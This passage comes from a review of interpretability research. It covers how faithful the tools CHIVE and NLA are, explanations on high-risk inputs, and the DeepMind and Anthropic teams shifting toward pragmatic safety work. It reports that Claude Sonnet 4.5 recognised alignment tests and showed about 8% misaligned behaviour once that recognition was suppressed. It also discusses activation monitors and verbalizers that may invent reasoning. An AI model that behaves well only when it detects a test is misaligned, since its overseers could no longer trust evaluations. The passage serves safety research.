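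CHIVE avoids this problem by selecting cases based on the model's behaviour, before anyone has seen what the tools produce. Its results still apply only to behaviour that is frequent, surprising and has a fairly concrete cause. Removing the filter for concrete causes, along with two other filters, didn't change the result for the tools.

Published successes also need to be compared with what people could have guessed without the tool. Karvonen and colleagues took four case studies from the NLA paper, including the Russian replies and the rhyming couplet, and described each behaviour to two older Claude models without giving the cause. In at least 60% of attempts at each case, the model's first three guesses included the cause that the NLA had suggested. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers, which may have made the guessing easier. Still, if good hypotheses are this easy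 to find, a tool is more useful for distinguishing them than for finding them, and the three tools didn't help to distinguish them.

### Rare, adversarial and unfamiliar inputs

Safety researchers have a serious objection to limiting claims to natural inputs. They worry most about inputs that are rare, designed by an adversary, or unlike any the model has processed before, and a guarantee for ordinary conversations doesn't cover these. Checking individual examples doesn't solve the problem, because it explains an incident only after it has happened. Someone relying on an explanation to stop an agent mid-task may not have time to generate several hundred more answers.

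*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar et al., 2024) calls for tests of how faithful explanations are in the worst case or, alternatively, on high-risk inputs.

The alternative, limiting the claim to dangerous cases, is much more practical. Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 gives a model access to someone's passwords. A random sample of 300 conversations would have a 97% chance of including none of these. If the developer instead draws all 300 from conversations of that kind and finds no wrong explanations, then explanations are probably wrong in fewer than 1% of such conversations. This check doesn't protect against an adversary who searches for the remaining failures, or against dangers that nobody thought to list.

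Developers also have to invent many of their high-risk inputs, and models may notice that they are being tested. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, but the model had also become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction linked to that recognition from its activations, the rate rose to about 8%. An explanation checked only on invented inputs could therefore be true only of how the model behaves in tests.

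CHIVE can run on high-risk material. The researchers applied it to conversations in which another model led the target through scenarios relevant to alignment, but they used those conversations to evaluate the trained Qwen models, not the three tools. How well the tools explain behaviour in such scenarios is still an open question.

### Two laboratories choose narrower goals

The account of Sonnet 4.5 comes from *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), in which Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved from aiming to reverse-engineer neural networks completely to working on specific safety problems. The team now measures progress with "proxy tasks", which have a checkable result and resemble the real goal closely enough that success would be evidence of progress towards it.

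One reason for the pragmatic approach is that interpretability's practical successes had come from very incomplete understanding, while anything close to a complete account still seemed far out of reach. Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, reports that Nanda sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AIs are thinking. Another reason is the team's experience with sparse autoencoders. For much of 2024, the team judged autoencoders by how accurately they reconstructed activations with few features, but could not say what a better score meant. Nanda and colleagues learned more when they tried the autoencoders on tasks. For instance, they had predicted that classifiers built from the features would cope better with unfamiliar data, and found that this was mostly false. They think more researchers should take the pragmatic approach, but they don't think ambitious work should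 stop.

Anthropic's team described a similar change in December 2026. Its main aim had been to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, but Lindsey writes that it now gives more weight to research likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is the investigations of real incidents. Another is that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve much more without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could, so the team wants monitors that inspect activations directly. CHIVE's results are a reason for caution, because needing such monitors more doesn't make the existing tools more accurate.

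A commenter on the DeepMind post, whom others call Richard, objected to the pragmatic approach, arguing that important discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity and that Newton and Darwin could not have explained in advance how their work would change the world. Another commenter replied that most progress comes from modest improvements. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues more specifically that interpretability methods take a lot of resources, and researchers compare them with methods that take fewer and look only at a model's behaviour. Only work that beats those methods then survives, whether or not it led to any understanding. On this view, NLAs fail by both standards, because nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a description, and the verbalizer may make up the reasoning it is supposed to reveal.

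That complaint is partly right about new methods, which may take years to beat a simple alternative. But without the comparison, nobody would have known that the three tools in CHIVE were mostly repeating the transcript.

The ambitious programme may also have been dismissed too early. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimates from preliminary audits that roughly 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Zvi Mowshowitz, who discusses this work in *I Can See Everything*, considers the result important but thinks some readers greatly exaggerate it. Bolukbasi and colleagues found clear patterns in random directions in BERT about as often as in neurons, so running the same audit on random directions would help to interpret the 90% figure.
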